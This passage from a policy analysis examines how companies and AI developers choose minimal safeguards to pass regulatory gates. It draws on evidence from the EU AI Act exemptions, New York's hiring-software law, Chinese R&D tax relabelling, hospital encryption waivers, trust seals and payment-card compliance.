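*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the reports that companies file with the US securities regulator, in which they must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The reports covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They missed 42% of fraud and scam incidents. In most of those, someone else had misused the company's system,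 and the losses fell mainly on the victims.

One would expect this pattern if harm to outsiders costs AI companies little. However, Allmendinger and colleagues studied what companies disclosed and did not measure what incidents cost them, so a risk missing from the disclosures may still have been expensive. Their sample also leaves out companies that did not file such reports, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

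Reputation affects a developer's choice only to the extent that the developer expects to be exposed. A developer who would bear the full harm if exposed, but expects exposure in half of cases, has an s of 0.5. In the worked example with no slack, that developer still chooses the filter.

### Customers, professional norms and reuse

A customer who inspects safeguards before buying can change the developer's choice even if no accident occurs. The list costs $730,000 more than the filter, so a developer who bears none of the harm from an accident would still build the list if choosing the filter meant an expected loss of more than $730,000 in profit from sales. A one-in-four chance of losing a contract worth $3 million in profit would be enough, since the expected loss is $750,000. This works only when the customer can tell a good safeguard from a poor one.

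Professional norms can have a similar effect, because some engineers would be unwilling to release a safeguard they knew to be weak. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus and argue that this matters more when a job has several parts. In the choice model, conscience acts like a higher s, since the developer gives weight to harm to others.

Norms vary from person to person, though. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on developers who used AI coding assistants without formal guidance on the security risks. Some invented their own precautions, such as restricting what an agent could do or reviewing its changes one at a time. These worked when applied, but less experienced developers often had none, so a company cannot count on whoever writes a safeguard to be careful.

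A good safeguard may also be worth building because it can be reused. Suppose the developer in the example plans two similar agents and can add the finished list to the second at no extra cost, while the filter needs the same work each time. Two filters cost $0.34 million and the list still costs $0.90 million, so the threshold for s falls from 0.61 to about 0.23. With six agents, the list is cheaper than six filters, even for a developer who bears none of the harm. If the filter can also be reused at no extra cost, the threshold for two agents is about 0.30.

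This reason to choose robust mitigations applies to large companies with many similar products, but not to a start-up with one product. But a safeguard that many products share could also cause common-cause failure.

### How agent developers describe their choices

The best direct evidence on how developers choose mitigations for agents comes from interviews with 35 IBM developers in *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026). Each developer came from a different product team and had worked on risks in user-facing agents. Each ranked up to five risks to their own product and explained the order. They then mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, and the controls they had used.

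The obstacles they described closely match the costs in the model. Twenty-two of the 35 mentioned the engineering cost of mitigation, which continues after launch because controls need maintenance. Ten said mitigation competed with business priorities, and nine had put it off because of time pressure. These counts measure how many people raised a subject, not how often it decided the outcome.

The developers' priorities suggest that s matters too. They paid more attention to risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, or the client's needs than to wider effects such as lost jobs. Eleven ranked risks partly by the consequences of breaking regulations. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from another team's component or seemed to be someone else's job. A developer in that position may act as if s were close to 0, even when the company as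 a whole would bear the losses from an accident.

Clients sometimes pushed in the other direction. One developer prioritized leaks of personal data through outside tools because clients always worried about them. Another said clients in regulated or high-stakes fields needed a record of every step an agent took.

In the interviews, twelve developers also described a conflict that the basic model omits, between mitigation and the agent's performance. Many controls work by restricting what the agent can do. If the list of destinations in the worked example also cost $200,000 a year in lost usefulness, the threshold for s would rise from 0.61 to about 0.78. With 15 days of slack, it would rise from 0.11 to about 0.28. Extra time before launch does not recover the usefulness lost to the finished control.

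Some developers chose substantial controls. One developer's agent had access to Google Search and to a sales database that could contain confidential information. The team made sure the agent never used the two together. A conjunctive gate is meant to encourage developers to break up dangerous combinations in much this way. Others used approval steps, limits on tools, fixed workflows or a second model to check the first.

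Developers knew that their other controls were weak. One had used a disclaimer about possible mistakes and called it "a crappy solution", adding that "it's easy to put a disclaimer". Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls relied on language models. Cost only partly explained the weak controls, since 13 developers said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist.

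Some developers gave a risk higher priority because nobody fully understood how to mitigate it, and lower priority when the solution looked straightforward. This seems to conflict with the prediction that developers choose whatever is easiest, but they were deciding which risk to work on, whereas the model concerns which measure they use once a gate requires one. A developer could worry most about the hardest problem and still pick the quickest way to pass a gate.

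A more serious problem is that the model assumes developers know how well each option works. Ten of the 35 struggled to assess risks in their agents, for instance because they had too few realistic examples to test on. If the developer in the worked example cannot tell that the list cuts the risk by 80% and the filter by only 20%, the clearest difference between them is the price. A developer who believes they work equally well will choose the filter because it is cheaper, even if liable for all the harm.

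The interviews by Lee and colleagues support the model's account of costs but do not test its prediction, because the participants were not choosing one measure to lift the verdict of a conjunctive gate. All 35 worked for one company and had experience of reducing risks, which may make them more careful than most developers. They were also describing their own conduct, and people may be reluctant to admit choosing a safeguard mainly to get past a rule.

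## Checking the prediction against legal exemptions

The IBM developers were describing everyday engineering choices, whereas companies that claim a legal exemption are trying to get past a gate. Some laws let them do it with a single change, including the European Union's AI Act and a New York City law on hiring software. A Chinese tax break for research spending works a little differently, but economists have measured how much of companies' response to it was real.

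### The exemption in the AI Act

The AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk by default, in eight areas that include employment, education, law enforcement and border control. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, then has to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the text of the exemption. A listed system escapes high-risk status if it meets any one of four conditions:

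- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading is an example.
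- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The whole rule is therefore:

high-risk = listed use and (profiling or none of the four conditions met)

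If a system does no profiling, its provider can exit this conjunctive gate in five ways: by meeting any one of the four conditions or by giving up the listed use. If the system profiles people, the provider must either give up the listed use or stop the profiling and meet one of the conditions.

The exemption also refers to risk in general, covering systems that do not pose "a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, says that this wording does not require a separate risk assessment once a system meets one of the conditions, and that such a system may qualify even though some risks remain.

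This also works against providers, because the Commission appears to leave no general exemption for a harmless system that meets none of the four conditions, as lawyers writing on LexBlog point out. The risk test still has some influence, because the Commission wants authorities to interpret each condition narrowly and to ask whether the system materially influences decisions. But nobody has to weigh the residual risk as a separate step, which is also true of the lethal trifecta.

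### Who decides, and on what evidence

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. Before launch, they must write down their assessment and register the system in an EU database. They must also give the assessment to national authorities on request. Under the draft, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, why the system is on the list, which condition it meets and why, and why it does no profiling.

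The draft does not require test results in that assessment. A provider could explain that its software only prepares files for a caseworker and never measure how often caseworkers simply follow its suggestions. Much also depends on the provider's wording, since the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Redescribing a system may take only a few pages of new text, so it is the obvious first choice for a provider who wants to do as little as possible.

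Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, a national authority with sufficient reason to doubt an exemption can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. The provider faces fines if it does not comply in time, or if it misclassified the system to get around the rules.

A provider who makes an honest mistake and corrects it promptly therefore seems to avoid a fine for the misclassification itself. Its position resembles that of the developer in the worked example, who tries the cheap filter first because a rejection has minor consequences. Misclassifying a system is riskier for a provider whose internal emails show that it aimed to avoid the rules. Even an honest provider may have to fix every affected system it has sold in the EU, which could cost far more than getting the classification right at the start.

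### How the draft guidelines block the cheapest exits

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which is a listed use. It wants to leave the high-risk category with as little work as possible, so it considers four changes.

The company could require a recruiter to confirm every ranking, but the Commission says a provider cannot gain the exemption simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. The recruiter's role matters only as evidence of what the software does, for example that it prepares material for a decision. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

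A developer could split a hiring product into three modules: one to extract skills from each CV, one to compare them with the job description, and one to rank the applicants. Each module might look procedural by itself, but the Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The Commission explicitly extends this approach to AI agents that work together. Joint assessment addresses the weakness that Wang and colleagues exposed by scanning agent add-ons one at a time.

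The company could prohibit customers, in its terms of service, from using the product for hiring. In its general principles, the European Commission says this is not enough if the company's marketing or examples promote that use. A product sold as suitable for almost anything may also count as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out the high-risk uses.

A company could argue that its ranking software is only preparatory, since a recruiter still makes the final choice. The Commission would disagree, because a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role. Even labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task.

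The company could qualify by having the software sort applications by the job applied for instead of ranking them. The Commission accepts a similar system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for without judging the applicants. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) gives another example from the draft, a tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's inputs. But the company's customers presumably bought the software for its rankings, so this change would remove most of what they pay for. It would also prevent the harm that ranking software was listed for.

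Some parts of the draft remain weak or unclear. Human review still helps a provider meet the condition on decision patterns, where the Commission asks for a review that is "meaningful and comprehensive". The provider can supply the information needed for this, but its customer decides how much time staff spend on the review. Anthropic's test of permission prompts showed that having a human reviewer does not guarantee a careful review.

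The draft is also inconsistent about agents. One paragraph applies the rule on combined systems to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Another seems to deny the exemption to any system that is part of a complex interconnected system, "such as agentic AI systems". Under the second paragraph, an agent that only looks for duplicate files might lose the exemption because it is part of such a system.

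The guidelines won't be binding even when the Commission finishes them, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing them. Its consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have adopted it by early December.

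### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end the registration of exempted systems. The Act treats these systems as posing no significant risk, so registering them costs providers money for little benefit. Providers would still have had to document their reasons for claiming the exemption and show them to any authority that asked.

An authority has to know a system exists before it can ask about it. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in January 2026, arguing that it would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good grounds. In effect, they worried that providers would comply minimally if nobody could see who had claimed it.

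Parliament and the member states kept the duty to register but reduced the information required. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It also no longer requires providers to register a short summary of the grounds for claiming the exemption or a list of the member states where the system is available.

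Providers still have to register which of the four conditions they rely on. Outsiders can therefore see that a company considers its software "preparatory" but not why. Authorities can still request the full assessment. It seems reasonable to spare a company with a sound case from publishing its reasons, but this also makes a weak case harder for journalists, researchers and customers to spot.

AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that consumer groups thought the wider deal weakened important protections, while industry groups called it a missed opportunity to simplify the law further. Both were reacting to the whole package, of which registration was a small part.

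The regulation also postponed the main high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records two missed deadlines for the standards and only one finished standard.

The postponement does not mention the section of the Act that contains the registration duty. But the exemption is in a postponed section, and it is hard to see how a provider could be required to register an exemption from rules that do not yet apply.

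The new dates create another exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its provider significantly changes the design. One unit lawfully on the market by then also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private-sector provider could therefore avoid the rules by launching in November 2027 and then making no significant design changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

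### New York's hiring law and "null compliance"

None of this shows how providers behave, because the exemption does not yet affect them. Employers can leave the scope of New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, by giving human judgement enough weight. The Commission wants to close this kind of way out.

The law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Each year, the employer must hire an independent auditor to check the software for race and gender bias, and must publish the results. It also has to tell applicants that it uses the software. These duties apply if the employer does any of the following:

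- relies solely on the software's output, such as a score or ranking
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- lets the output overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

An employer has to avoid all three to be out of scope, but a single policy can do that. Suppose a company gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and work experience 20%, and never lets the score overrule a recruiter. The software is then out of scope, but moving one percentage point from the interview to the score would bring it into scope. The software would rank the applicants in the same order either way, and an outsider could not tell which weights the company used.

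In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The researchers explain why these figures cannot show that nearly all the employers were evading the law.

An employer with no published audit might not use such software. It might use the software without having heard of the law, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the software is out of scope. It might still be looking for an auditor in what was then a new profession. Some employers may have completed an audit and decided not to publish it because of the legal risk, and others may have posted it where the students did not find it. If the students found no notice, the employer may have sent it to applicants by email or post.

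The researchers call this "null compliance", a term that describes what the public knows rather than what the employer has done. Investigators don't know which employers the law covers, so they can count those who show that they comply but not those who break it.

The researchers found no reliable figure for how many of the 391 employers use software within the law's scope, so finding 18 with published audits is consistent with either fairly good or very poor compliance. If 10% of the employers used such software, that would be about 39 employers, and nearly half of them would have published an audit. If 60% did, it would be about 235 employers, and fewer than 8% would have published one.

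The published audits may also be a selective sample. Auditors compare the rates at which the software selects different groups, and American employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If the software selects 50% of men and 38% of women, for example, the ratio is 0.76. The law requires employers to publish the results but sets no minimum ratio. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have withheld them or decided that the law didn't apply.

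Employers had reasons to stay quiet. The researchers calculated a maximum fine of $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit could give plaintiffs useful evidence. The city relied on complaints, and the law gave it no power to look for violations itself. The researchers knew of no complaints by the time they published, but applicants who never learn that software scored their applications have little basis for one.

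An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 suggests that the city's checks on compliance with the law were weak. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential problems among the same companies.

The auditors identified 17 potential violations but did not prove them. Even if only six were real, the city would have found about one in six. That is far below the 81% chance of rejection needed to deter the developer in the worked example, so an employer who expected such weak checks would have little reason to choose anything more expensive than the minimum.

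Neither the audit nor the student investigation shows how many employers adjusted the weight of human judgement to escape the law. The New York evidence supports the narrower conclusion that even a careful investigator can't tell whether a company is really exempt if companies decide for themselves whether a gate applies and don't have to disclose that decision. This is a strong argument for the EU's decision to keep registration.

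### Measured relabelling in China

Measuring relabelling requires data on what companies report and on where the reported amounts came from. The economists Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu had both for China. Their 2021 study, *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used the government's tax records.

China taxed the profits of most companies at 25%, but companies that qualified as high-technology firms paid only 15%. To qualify, a small company had to spend at least 6% of its sales on research and development (R&D), a medium-sized one 4% and a large one 3%. Companies also had to meet other requirements, such as staff qualifications.

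Economists call a threshold like this a notch, where a tiny change in what someone does or reports causes a large jump in what they owe. A medium-sized company with sales of 100 million yuan and a taxable profit of 10 million pays 2.5 million yuan in tax if it spends 3.9% of sales on R&D, but 1.5 million if it spends 4%. Spending another 100,000 yuan on R&D therefore cuts its tax by 1 million yuan.

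A similar company that spends only 1% of sales on R&D would need to spend another 3 million yuan to reach the threshold. The tax saving alone would not justify that much real research, but it might justify relabeling that amount of other costs as R&D. New York's rule on weights and the AI Act's cut-off date for systems already on the market also have notches.

The researchers looked for companies bunching just above each threshold. Without the tax break, the number of companies should change smoothly as the R&D share rises, so a gap just below the threshold and a crowd just above it show that companies were responding to the tax break. Bunching doesn't show whether the extra research was real, so the researchers also examined other administrative costs. Chinese companies recorded R&D under administrative expenses, which made it fairly easy to relabel other administrative costs as R&D. Those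 other costs were unusually low for companies just above the threshold, a sudden drop that relabelling would cause but real research would not.

The researchers then built a model of companies' choices and estimated that 24.2% of reported R&D was relabelled spending and the rest was real. They also estimated that doubling real R&D would raise a company's productivity by 9%.

The 24.2% is a share of all reported R&D, including research that companies would have done without the tax break, so relabelling must make up a larger share of the rise. If a company would have spent 2% of sales on R&D anyway and reports 4%, relabelling at the average rate would account for about 0.97 percentage points of the 2-point rise. Roughly half of the rise would then be real, compared with about three-quarters of the company's total reported R&D.

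This only partly supports the prediction that a developer will choose the easiest way through a gate. Many companies relabeled other costs as research when a label was enough, but they did not rely entirely on relabeling. They had only so many costs to relabel, and the chance of getting caught presumably grew with the amount. Some companies close to the threshold could also reach it with a little real research.

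AI developers may do less of the real work, because research benefits the company that pays for it, whereas a safeguard that protects strangers may not benefit its developer. The true share of token measures at an AI gate could therefore be well above the Chinese figure, although strict checking could push it below.

In the researchers' simulations, a sharp threshold encouraged R&D more effectively than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling was common. A rule-writer who knows that some companies will relabel may therefore still do better with a threshold than with a reward for every yuan reported.

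### How closely these cases match an AI gate

On the four features that make a case comparable, the exemptions score as follows:

| Case | One measure suffices | The company chooses it | Weak check on quality | Delay is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act exemption | Yes, unless the system profiles people | Yes | Partly: providers assess themselves, but authorities can overrule them | Probably |
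| Local Law 144 | Yes, if one policy avoids all three triggers | Yes | Yes | A little |
| China's tax break | Partly: there were other requirements | Partly: real or relabelled spending, or both | Partly | A little |

The AI Act is the closest match. A high-risk system must comply before it goes on the market, so an exemption can bring the launch forward, much as a quick mitigation does at an AI safety gate. In New York, an employer might have to wait for an auditor, but it can fill a vacancy without the software while it waits. Chinese companies had a tax year to reach the threshold, and missing it cost them money but didn't delay a product.

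China has by far the best measurement, but its gate rewarded spending rather than safety. New York has the right kind of choice and a weak check, but no way to see who used the exemption. The AI Act could eventually supply both the choice and the measurement, because the EU database will record which condition each provider claims. If most providers claim whichever condition takes the least work, and authorities then reject many of those claims, that would be much more direct evidence for the prediction than any of these cases now offers.

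## Checking the prediction against security safe harbours and certificates

Until providers start registering exemptions under the AI Act, the best-measured match to an AI safety gate comes from American hospitals. Most US states require an organisation that loses personal data to tell the people concerned, which is expensive and embarrassing. Many of them waive this duty for encrypted data, meaning data scrambled so that only someone with a secret key can read them. The waiver is a safe harbour, a legal provision that removes a duty or liability from anyone who has taken a named measure. In its simplest form, the rule is:

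notify = personal data lost and data not encrypted

One measure is enough to exempt an organisation from the duty, and the most generous laws accept encryption of any quality. But the law specifies the measure, so an organisation can choose only how thoroughly to encrypt, and no product launch depends on the exemption. The case can show whether organisations use an easy exemption and how much good that does, but not which of several qualifying measures they would prefer.

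### Hospitals and encryption

In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) followed 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008. They combined a yearly survey of hospitals' computer systems with a list of data losses that volunteers had compiled from news reports and freedom of information requests. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicised loss.

Hospitals did respond to the waivers. The share using encryption rose from 38% to 52% in states that passed a law with a blanket waiver, but only from 50% to 54% in states without a blanket waiver. The waiver states started lower, so part of the gap could be catching up. As a check, Miller and Tucker looked at states whose laws exempted hospitals, where a waiver gave hospitals no benefit. Encryption there grew no faster with a waiver than without one. This suggests the waivers had an effect, although the waiver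 states in that group started at 47% and had less catching up to do.

Miller and Tucker found that hospitals using encryption were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a publicised loss in a given year (95% interval 0.14 to 0.65), after adjusting for each hospital's size, finances and other software. That is about four more hospitals per thousand each year, compared with an average of 19 per thousand.

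This correlation might arise because hospitals with especially valuable data both buy encryption and attract more thieves. Miller and Tucker used the waivers to separate cause from correlation. Legislators wrote these laws mainly with banks and shops in mind, so a blanket waiver gives a hospital a reason to encrypt that is unrelated to its own risk of losing data. Any change in losses that follows from the waivers is therefore more likely to come from encryption itself. When they modelled the decision to encrypt and the risk of a loss together, the estimate grew to 1.5 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.9.

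| Comparison | Extra publicised losses among hospitals using encryption (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Adjusted for state and year only | 1.2 |
| Also adjusted for size and finances | 0.6 |
| Also adjusted for other software | 0.4 |
| Each hospital compared with itself over time | 1.7 |
| Joint model using the waivers | 1.5 |
| Joint model without losses found in official state databases | 1.2 |

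Every version of the model gives an effect with the same sign, but the size is uncertain. In the joint model, a waiver raised the use of encryption by about 11 percentage points. If encryption adds 1.5 points to the risk of a publicised loss, the waivers themselves added about 0.17 points (0.11 × 1.5), or roughly 11 of the approximately 330 losses in the whole sample. That is too few cases to estimate the effect as precisely as the interval suggests, and the result probably depends heavily on the model's assumptions. An earlier, linear version gave estimates that Miller and Tucker themselves considered implausibly large.

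The survey also asked only whether a hospital used encryption, so a hospital that had encrypted one server counted the same as one that had encrypted every laptop. The study counted publicised losses rather than harm to patients, so the theft of an encrypted laptop counted if the local paper reported it, even if nobody read the files. Miller and Tucker think it very likely that encryption limits the harm when someone steals data. All nine news stories that mentioned a lawsuit concerned hospitals that had adopted encryption, which is evidence against this, but nine stories are too few to settle the matter.

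Miller and Tucker suggest that losses may rise because staff take less care of a laptop they believe to be encrypted, or because managers neglect to control who inside the hospital can open the files, but they had no data on either. In the simpler model, encryption was associated with more lost equipment and more fraud by insiders, but not with more theft. In the joint model, only the increase in fraud was statistically significant, which doesn't particularly support the explanation that staff were careless with laptops. Encryption does not stop an insider with legitimate access. The mortgage company Countrywide advertised its encryption, but between 2006 and 2008 an employee downloaded up to two million customers' records to sell.

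Another of their conjectures, which bears directly on safety gates, is that hospitals that encrypted because of the law may have done it less thoroughly than hospitals that wanted to protect their data anyway. The joint model measures the effect on the first group, so this minimal compliance would help to explain why the joint estimate is larger than 0.4. But it remains a guess, because there is no measure of how well each hospital encrypted. There is fairly strong evidence that a waiver draws organisations towards the named measure and that publicised losses did not fall, but only indirect evidence that organisations implemented the measure badly.

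### Waivers that depend on the key

Encrypted data are only as safe as the key. In August 2006 a thief took a laptop containing details of 28,400 patients from a Detroit nurse's car. The laptop was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with it.

A blanket waiver covers a loss like that. Of the 41 breach laws that Miller and Tucker list for the end of 2008 (40 states and the District of Columbia), 26 had a blanket waiver and five had no explicit one. In the other ten, the waiver didn't apply if someone had also taken the key:

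notify = personal data lost and (data not encrypted or key also taken)

The extra clause makes the credit rule better, because credit then depends on whether the measure still worked when it was needed. It adds no burden for an organisation that looks after its keys. We can't tell from the study whether the clause led to better encryption, because Miller and Tucker compared blanket waivers with everything else and did not analyse the ten conditional laws separately.

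Tennessee had a blanket waiver for encrypted data, and lawyers disagreed about whether a 2016 amendment removed it. The statute had mentioned encryption in its definitions of both a breach and personal information, and the legislature deleted the mention in the definition of a breach. McAnally (2016), in *Tennessee Amends Its Data Breach Notification Laws*, described Tennessee as the first state to remove its encryption safe harbour, and many other lawyers read the change the same way. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, argued that the main waiver had survived, because data still counted as personal information only if the name or the accompanying number was unencrypted.

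In *Law and Technology Disconnect*, the law firm FBT Gibbons complained that the new text, read literally, required a company to notify its customers when a thief took an encrypted laptop that nobody could open. This is a reasonable objection to withdrawing credit altogether, because a company that had properly secured its laptops would get no more relief than one that had done nothing. The hospital figures also suggest that some organisations encrypt because of the relief.

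In April 2017 the Tennessee legislature restored the waiver in a narrower form, with two tests of quality. No notice is required for a breach of encrypted data unless the key is also compromised, and the law now defines encryption more clearly (Manisco 2017). The definition refers to the federal standard FIPS 140-2 (text at FindLaw). The 2016 wording had been in force for only nine months, and lawyers disagreed about what it meant, so the episode is very weak evidence of how companies behave without a waiver.

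### Who buys a trust seal

A company that holds a certificate gets credit because an outsider has vouched for its safeguards. The risk is adverse selection, in which the companies most eager to be certified are the least trustworthy. A dishonest website gains more than an honest one from looking honest, so dishonest sites may be especially likely to apply for a seal of approval that is easy to get.

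The economist Benjamin Edelman (not the Edelman who wrote *Working Law*) tested this on about half a million popular websites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). He compared the lists of sites holding privacy seals from two organisations, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated systems signed up to each site with a fresh email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and checked downloads for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal.

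The difference shrank but remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. This makes it less likely that TRUSTe's members did worse only because they ran more complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. The difference also seems to have grown with time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The comparison over time assumes that sites had not changed their behaviour since they joined.

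TRUSTe relied largely on sites' own assessments, and the sites paid its fees. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both accounts could be true. Edelman's figures show that sites with the seal were worse than average, but not that the seal made any site worse, and those sites might have been even worse without the changes TRUSTe required. SiteAdvisor also tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules mostly didn't cover, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

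BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy. This is weak evidence for strict checks, because four more untrustworthy sites would have eliminated the difference from uncertified sites. Strictness also had drawbacks. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the scheme to new applicants.

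The seals lifted no legal duty, so they resemble a conjunctive gate less closely than the encryption waivers do. But they raise a possibility that the choice model leaves out. If some developers can choose whether to seek clearance, those with the most dangerous systems may be most eager to get it with little effort. Cleared systems could then be riskier than a random sample.

### The allegations against Delve

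A certificate with no real audit behind it is a worse problem than a lax one. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver (2026), accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of selling such certificates. The writer alleged in *Delve* that the company fabricated evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and used audit firms that approved whatever they received. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) identifies the certificates as SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's security controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

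Delve denies this. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve attributed the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. According to a timeline by Infinity Compliance, one of Delve's founders called the allegations "falsified", and the company described itself as software that connects customers with independent auditors. Delve also said a malicious actor had posed as a customer to obtain its data. In April it parted ways with its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator. Several clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, said they were moving to competitors.

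None of that is a finding, and no court or regulator appears to have made one. Customers may leave a supplier because of a rumour. If the allegations are true, they describe fraud rather than minimal compliance. The accuser claims that Delve delivered certificates so quickly through fabrication. That would fit the prediction that time pressure favours token measures, but an unproven accusation can't count as evidence for it.

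### Payment cards and lapsed controls

Companies that handle payment cards follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It has many requirements, so no single measure satisfies it. But under the standard, companies can reduce or replace the work in two ways.

The first is scope reduction. The standard applies to systems that store, process or transmit card data, and to others that could affect their security. Suppose a hotel has 500 computers on one network and keeps card numbers on some of them. All 500 are likely to be in scope. If the hotel moves its payments to 20 machines on a properly separated network, the other 480 can drop out of scope. If it sends guests to a payment company's website to pay and never handles card numbers, most of the requirements no longer apply.

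Properly separating the two networks removes the condition, and a thief who gets into the hotel's network finds no cards to steal. But if someone forgets a connection between them, the condition has only been redescribed, because the 480 machines are out of scope on the diagram but still useful to an attacker. Whether the separation works therefore depends on whether someone tests the boundary.

The second is the compensating control. A company that can't meet a requirement as written, for a genuine technical or business reason, may use another measure that serves the same purpose and gives similar protection. For example, an old system that can't encrypt stored card numbers might sit on an isolated network with tight access controls and constant monitoring. The substitute has to go beyond what the standard already requires, so a company can't count a measure it already had to take. A plain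 conjunctive gate has no test for whether a substitute is equivalent.

The best-known figures on this standard concern how long compliance lasts. They come from Verizon, which sells security assessments and has reported on companies between their annual checks. *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* (2015) reported that nearly 80% of businesses failed these interim assessments. The share of organisations in full compliance rose to about 55% in 2016, then fell. *Payment security compliance declines* (2019) recorded a drop from 52.5% to 36.7% in a single year, and *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) put the figure at 27.9%.

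These numbers make compliance look worse than it is, because a company that misses one requirement counts as a failure. According to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount*, the last figure came from 334 assessments covering 68,992 controls, or about 207 per assessment. If each control independently had a 99.4% chance of being in place, only about 29% of companies would have all 207 (0.994²⁰⁷), so a lapse rate of well under 1% per control could produce Verizon's result. Lapses probably cluster in careless companies, which would change this calculation, and the assessments are not a random sample of businesses.

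For a gate that lifts after a single mitigation, the lapse rate of that control matters more than the rate of full compliance. If the lapse rate is as low as 0.6%, most mitigations would still be working at the next check. But 0.6% is an average over 207 controls, many of which hardly ever change, while a list of permitted destinations for an AI agent might need editing every week. In an interview with the PCI Security Standards Council, Chris Novak of Verizon said that controls companies install just to satisfy a requirement tend to fail when their surroundings change.

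Verizon also found that no organisation it investigated after a breach had been fully compliant at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security*. This is weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches, because almost half of all companies fell out of compliance within a year anyway, and investigators presumably look harder for faults after a breach than assessors do on an ordinary visit.

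### Cyber Essentials

The strongest case for a basic certificate comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme with five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, control over user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. A company assesses itself for the ordinary certificate and an outside body verifies its answers, while for the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, independent assessors test a sample of its systems. Both certificates last a year.

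The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) from DSIT, the British technology ministry, cites 2022 insurance data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, later gave a figure of 92%. In a speech titled *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK minister claimed that the government "can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

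The insurance figures are not proof, because organisations choose whether to get certified. Cyber Essentials may attract careful companies, whereas trust seals seem to have attracted bad websites. Cyber Essentials users told DSIT's researchers that they would very probably have adopted the controls without the scheme. They also rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never held the certificate. Some certified organisations get free insurance with the certificate and may be less likely to remember to claim on it.

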